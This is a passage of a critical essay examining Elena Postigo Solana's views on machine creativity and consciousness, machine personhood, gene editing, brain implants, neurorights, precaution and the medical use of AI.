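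These results refute the claim that machines cannot be creative, if "creative" means able to produce work that is new, valuable and far from obvious. Tao's remark about brute force is relevant because Postigo contrasts human thought with the shuffling of data. A proof that passes every check is still a proof even if, as a critic could say, the machine only simulated creativity in producing it. In *Transhumanismo, neuroética y persona humana* (2015), Vásquez Del Aguila and Postigo Solana repeated the transhumanists' definition of superintelligence as an intellect that would outdo the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. Two theorems do not amount to superintelligence, but they do show that scientific creativity is not a safe way to distinguish people from machines.

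The new results do not affect Penrose's thesis. He never denied that a computer could find particular proofs or counterexamples, and no list of successes can show that *all* mathematical understanding is algorithmic. But Postigo can no longer infer that a machine is uncreative because it is algorithmic. She could still define creativity so that it requires awareness, as when a composer means something by a phrase. A machine's lack of creativity would then not be separate evidence that it lacks awareness, because she would have to establish the lack of awareness first.

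### Evidence about awareness

People can respond correctly to things they do not consciously perceive. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex insist they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to objects there far more accurately than chance. If a human brain can perform a task without awareness, a machine could too. A chatbot's reports about itself are even weaker evidence of consciousness than its performance. Its makers train it on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings, so it would probably describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any.

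Researchers therefore look at how a system works as well as what it does. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Derek Shiller and colleagues assessed large language models from 2024 under several competing theories of consciousness. Supporters of one theory look for a "global workspace", which makes information available to many specialised processes at once. Supporters of other theories ask whether a system represents its own mental states, or whether it has a living body. Shiller and colleagues concluded that the evidence counts against those models being conscious, but not decisively, and that it is much weaker than the evidence against simpler AI systems being conscious.

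That supports Postigo's "no" for the models of 2024 but not her "never". The result also depends on how much weight each theory deserves, which is not agreed. The question in Telos' *¿Estamos preparados para detectar la consciencia en las máquinas?*, whether scientists could detect consciousness in machines if it arose, still has no accepted answer. The scientists closest to Postigo's position are those who connect consciousness with life. The British neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, thinks consciousness probably depends on how living bodies regulate and maintain themselves. His view is close to her remark about a life principle, but he offers it as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and it requires no spirit.

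### Machines as persons

In 2009 Postigo Solana called it paradoxical that transhumanists would count apparently intelligent machines as persons. On the functionalist view, a device could gain a status that people in a coma had lost. She thought this followed from treating people, animals and machines as differing only in complexity. The two results do not contradict each other, and Singer, for instance, can accept both. They seem paradoxical only to someone who already believes that the coma patient is a person. Many people do believe this, and her example gives them a good reason to doubt the functionalist view.

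The law could make machines persons in a much thinner sense, as it does with companies. Cortina (2026) recounts how the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament proposed in May 2016 to give the most advanced autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons". The stated purpose was to let people harmed by the robots' decisions obtain compensation. The plan failed, partly because more than 200 experts opposed it. Cortina (2025) is glad that it failed but finds the experts' reasons debatable. They held that robots must serve humanity above all else, which treats robots as instruments. A liability scheme would not require a robot to feel anything, so neither the proposal nor its defeat helps settle whether a machine could have dignity.

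Postigo's own criterion for moral status is origin. She wrote in 2009 that dignity begins with the generation of a human being and ends at death, and in 2022 she made human parentage the test of being human. A machine that really suffered would fail this test. A criterion ought to give a tolerable answer for such a machine, even if she could say that none will ever exist. The Transhumanist Declaration gives one, because it favours the well-being of all sentient beings and names artificial intelligences among them.

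She might view the suffering machine as she views animals. In 2022 Postigo Solana described kindness to animals as a moral attitude that legislators should not turn into rights. People then ought not to torment the machine, but it would have no claim of its own against them. This position is reasonable for a machine with the inner life of a mouse, but much harder to defend for one that could reason, make plans and object to its treatment.

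Her tradition has a broader definition of a person. The sixth-century Roman philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, and Aquinas adopted the definition. It does not mention human parents, and Christians have always applied the word "person" to God and the angels. A personalist could still exclude machines by arguing that they are not substances in Aristotle's sense but collections of parts that someone assembled for a purpose. Unlike an appeal to parentage, that argument would at least concern what the machine is rather than where it came from. If Postigo relied on parentage alone, a conscious machine could raise the same question against her that she asked in 2009, about who decides which beings have dignity.

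## Which technologies she would allow, and by what test

Postigo does not reject enhancement as such. In her 2022 article, she describes the prudent improvement of particular aspects of bodily or mental life as continuing a cultural history that began in prehistory. A year earlier, she told Miner that people were already starting to consider improving human beings through genetics, robotics and AI, and that there could be "a good use" of science and technology.

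She has since become stricter. In her 2025 article, Postigo Solana writes that brain-computer interfaces should be used for therapy, not enhancement, and that doctors should intervene only for the good of the whole person. But she also asks that nobody be excluded because of "technological improvements", which makes little sense if she wants none. She doesn't name an enhancement she would approve. Judging by her criteria, the most likely candidates are mild, reversible ones that adults choose for themselves.

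### The test

In 2022 she proposed examining each intervention separately, by its object, intention, circumstances and means, and then making a prudent decision. The scheme comes from Aquinas. The object is what a person does, the intention is the aim, and the circumstances include who is affected and the probable consequences. In this tradition all of them must be good, so a good aim cannot justify a bad act. For example, a surgeon who kills one patient to save five others with the organs has a good intention, but the act is still wrong because its object is a killing. Prudence here means Aristotle's *phronesis*, the practical judgement that applies general principles to a particular case.

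When Miner asked her about ethical limits, Postigo declined to give a single criterion, because a genetic alteration and a nanorobot are very different. She listed three groups of goods to protect: people's life, integrity and health; their conscience, freedom and privacy; and fairness, meaning that an intervention should not discriminate or increase inequality. She also wants to avoid harm to future generations.

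In her 2021 article, submitted to *Cuadernos de Bioética* three days before the interview appeared, Postigo Solana surveys the "NBIC" technologies (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). She ends with questions that every researcher should ask before using these technologies on people. She therefore expects scientists to apply the test themselves, before an ethics committee or a court becomes involved.

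The three groups of goods can conflict, and she did not rank them in the interview. She faults Beauchamp and Childress for the same omission. Sgreccia's principles partly resolve the problem, because he puts physical life first, as the condition of every other good. But his ranking does not settle the many decisions about technology that do not set life against freedom.

### Gene editing

CRISPR is a tool for changing DNA. A guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen sequence, and the cell alters the gene as it repairs the cut. Sometimes the enzyme also cuts elsewhere, which biologists call an off-target effect. Somatic editing changes only the treated patient, whereas germline editing changes embryos, eggs or sperm, so descendants inherit the result.

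In *¿Quién decide hasta dónde puede llegar la ciencia?*, Tomé (2026) gives Casgevy as an example of the somatic kind. Casgevy, the first CRISPR therapy to be approved, treats two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia. Doctors remove the patient's blood-forming cells, edit them to produce fetal haemoglobin again, and return them after chemotherapy has cleared the bone marrow. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

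In 2025 Postigo Solana said that somatic editing is morally permissible when it is safe and has proven results. She does not discuss Casgevy there, but her rule seems to cover it, since the object is the treatment of the patient's own cells and the intention is a cure. Fairness is harder to establish, because the American list price is about $2.2 million.

Postigo opposes germline editing, at least while its effects are unknown. In the interview about her Tirant lo Blanch volume, online by May 2026, she told Universidad Francisco de Vitoria that the consequences could be unpredictable and seriously affect "the integrity of the human being". The Chinese scientist He Jiankui's 2018 experiment illustrates the risks. As Tomé recounts, his team edited 31 embryos from seven couples in which the father had HIV, aiming to alter a gene involved in infection. They implanted thirteen embryos in five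 women, and three children were born. The team failed to produce the intended changes, and the variant they wanted may make people more vulnerable to other infections. The experiment would presumably fail Postigo's test on almost every count, especially since doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child.

Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, is a more difficult case. Tomé reports that two American companies, Manhattan Project and Preventive, have begun research on editing embryos to eliminate Huntington's and other serious diseases. If they made the method safe, Postigo's objection about unknown effects would no longer apply. But they would almost certainly have to experiment on embryos and discard many of them, and her belief that an embryo is a person rules that out. She could therefore oppose the research even if she had no objection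 to the finished treatment. Editing sperm-producing cells inside an adult's body might avoid this problem, and her criteria do not seem to rule it out.

She also rejects embryo selection, which many couples now use to avoid passing on such diseases, and calls it discriminatory. She would therefore accept few of the ways these couples could have a healthy child of their own. Spanish law only partly matches her position. Spain has joined the Oviedo Convention, which prohibits inheritable changes to the genome, but allows doctors to select embryos to avoid serious disease.

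### Devices in the brain

Postigo's favourite example of good neurotechnology is an interface that restores speech. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described one that used 256 electrodes, which they had implanted in the part of the brain that controls speech in a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. When he tried to talk, software converted the signals into speech sounds and then into the most probable words, with about 97 percent accuracy. Postigo calls the potential of such devices enormous. But the condition she set in 2025, that they carry no risk, is too strict, because brain surgery always carries some.

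In 2021, Postigo raised the opposite case with Miner, a computer that gives the brain orders. She called it "an ethical problem" because the orders could condition a person's freedom or conscience. She didn't say she would ban such a machine, but a device designed to steer its user's decisions would have a bad object in her scheme, and it is hard to see how she could permit it.

Real devices can fall between the two. A speech interface works by predicting words, so its user needs a way to reject a sentence he did not mean. Other implants stimulate the brain as well as recording from it. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose implant let him move but made him manic. With the current off, he was clear-headed but bedridden, and in that state he chose to have it switched on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Postigo's first group of goods supports leaving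 the implant on, and her second supports switching it off, although the second also includes his freedom to decide. Someone applying her test would have to rely on prudence, and two prudent people could disagree.

### Neurorights

"Neurorights" are proposed legal protections for the brain and mind. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno set out four in a 2017 article: cognitive liberty (the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (protection from unwanted changes to a person's sense of who they are). In 2025 Postigo Solana cited the article and wrote of recognising "possible neurorights", giving cognitive liberty and mental privacy as examples. In the later interview she put more weight on existing law, saying the task was less to invent entirely new rights than to apply privacy, freedom and intimacy rigorously to a new setting.

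Supporters of new rights reply that privacy law was written for information people disclose or leave behind, and that it relies heavily on consent. A brain recording might show something a person has not expressed or even noticed, and people cannot meaningfully consent to revealing something they don't know about. It is also unclear which established right protects someone whose character changes under brain stimulation. Postigo's side can answer that courts have extended existing rights to cover telephones and computers. Creating a separate right to mental privacy might even imply that the ordinary right to privacy had never covered the mind.

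Chile has gone furthest towards special protection. In 2021 its legislators amended the constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later the Supreme Court cited both the amendment and older rights to privacy and integrity when it ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete the brain data of a former senator, Guido Girardi. In 2024 Colorado and California instead added neural data to their existing privacy laws. Neither the recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025 nor Spain's 2021 charter of digital rights is legally binding. Going into 2026, most of the binding law followed the approach Postigo prefers.

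### Certainty and the cost of waiting

Postigo Solana ended her 2022 article with the rule that people should not act, even for a desirable and achievable aim, unless they know with certainty that the act is good and it is clear that it will have no negative effects. In the interview about the book, however, she said that the challenge is "not to hold technology back, but to steer it".

Taken literally, the rule would block nearly all of it. Two of the 31 Casgevy patients did not get the hoped-for result, and the chemotherapy can leave people infertile. No one can be certain what will happen to the first human patient in any trial, however well the animal tests went. Just before stating the rule, Postigo herself draws on the French thinker Edgar Morin to argue that human action always has unforeseen consequences. If that is true, nobody can ever satisfy the rule.

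Waiting also does harm, because patients die while researchers look for more evidence. It can also prolong unfairness. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (Cherry and Fan, 2026) reports the argument that enhancement may be morally required to offset the unequal talents and genetic advantages people are born with. Diéguez takes a middle position in his interview with Catalán. He dismisses eternal life as science fiction but thinks longer and improved lives are possible, and wants them to be equally available and regulated.

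In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord argued against excessive caution. They ask anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be better. If lowering it would also be bad, the objector needs to explain why the present level is about the best possible. An objector who cannot explain this may simply be attached to the way things are.

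In their second thought experiment, a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a safe gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence is about to rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains to prevent this, so it is difficult to argue that the higher level is bad in itself.

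Postigo's best reply is that Bostrom and Ord's test concerns results, whereas she objects to some acts, such as discarding embryos, whatever their results. Where her worry is uncertainty, she can admit that the present level of intelligence is not special and still refuse a risky way of raising it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks of a change can be a good reason against it. This argument from risk is strongest for germline editing, because a mistake would pass to people who never agreed to it and could be very hard to undo. It is much weaker for a reversible treatment that an informed adult has chosen.

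Instead of requiring certainty, she would do better to ask for stronger evidence the more people a mistake could harm and the harder it would be to correct. Most of her 2025 verdicts already fit this rule. Unlike her 2022 rule, it would also be compatible with steering technology.

### Liberty and the state

Postigo warns libertarian defenders of enhancement that new legal rights bring more legislation and less freedom. Her warning depends on a distinction between liberty, the capacity for moral action that every human being has by nature, and liberties, the permissions that a government grants as legal rights. Following the Spanish political theorist Dalmacio Negro, she treats these liberties and the rights attached to them as political myths, founding ideas that people invoke but may not question.

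She thinks the process reinforces itself, because the new laws displace tradition, courtesy and individual judgement, and people who have lost real freedom in this way ask for more liberties. In her view, each concession to enhancement would therefore further erode personal freedom.

She could have cited Britain, where the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and Parliament created an authority in 1990 to license fertility clinics and embryo research. A right to edit one's children would probably need at least as much supervision. But enforcing a ban also takes inspectors and courts, and a libertarian who wants to repeal one is asking for less legislation.

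The argument also counts against Postigo's own proposals, since governments would have to legislate to secure fair access to treatment or to protect brain data. She can reasonably warn enthusiasts that permitting a technology usually leads to regulation, but this gives her no reason to prefer banning it.

### Governing AI

Her proposals for AI are mostly about medicine. In November 2024 she moderated a discussion of AI and health at the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation in Madrid. The speakers called AI "mechanised intelligence", according to Comillas' *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on Bioethics* (2024). In her 2025 article she expects AI to improve medicine, for instance by finding tumours earlier in scans. She wants a health professional involved whenever it is used, and says a machine should not replace the person who tells a patient the diagnosis. She also wants doctors involved when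 people use medical chatbots, especially when the user is a child with mental health problems.

Keeping a doctor involved does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about 76 percent on written cases, barely more than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. Postigo, though, bases her rule on the fear that patients will become mere numbers and that nobody will take responsibility for an automated decision. These are good reasons for having a doctor break bad news or answer for a mistake, but not for letting the doctor overrule the machine whenever their diagnoses differ.

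She also asks for transparency, explainable decisions, protection against bias and "mechanisms of ethical control", but doesn't specify who should run them. She mainly places her hope in the ethical training of scientists and engineers, who should learn habits such as truthfulness and prudence and apply them from the start of their work. This may work well in a university laboratory, but a company under competitive pressure has stronger reasons to ignore its own doubts and would probably need outside inspection.

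Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject at length in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. *Dos novedades bioéticas de la encíclica "Magnifica Humanitas"* (Lafferriere, 2026) places the encyclical in the tradition of Catholic social teaching and describes its theme as safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. In her known statements from 2025 and 2026, Postigo does not discuss the encyclical, the regulation of the most powerful AI models, or how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend (alignment).
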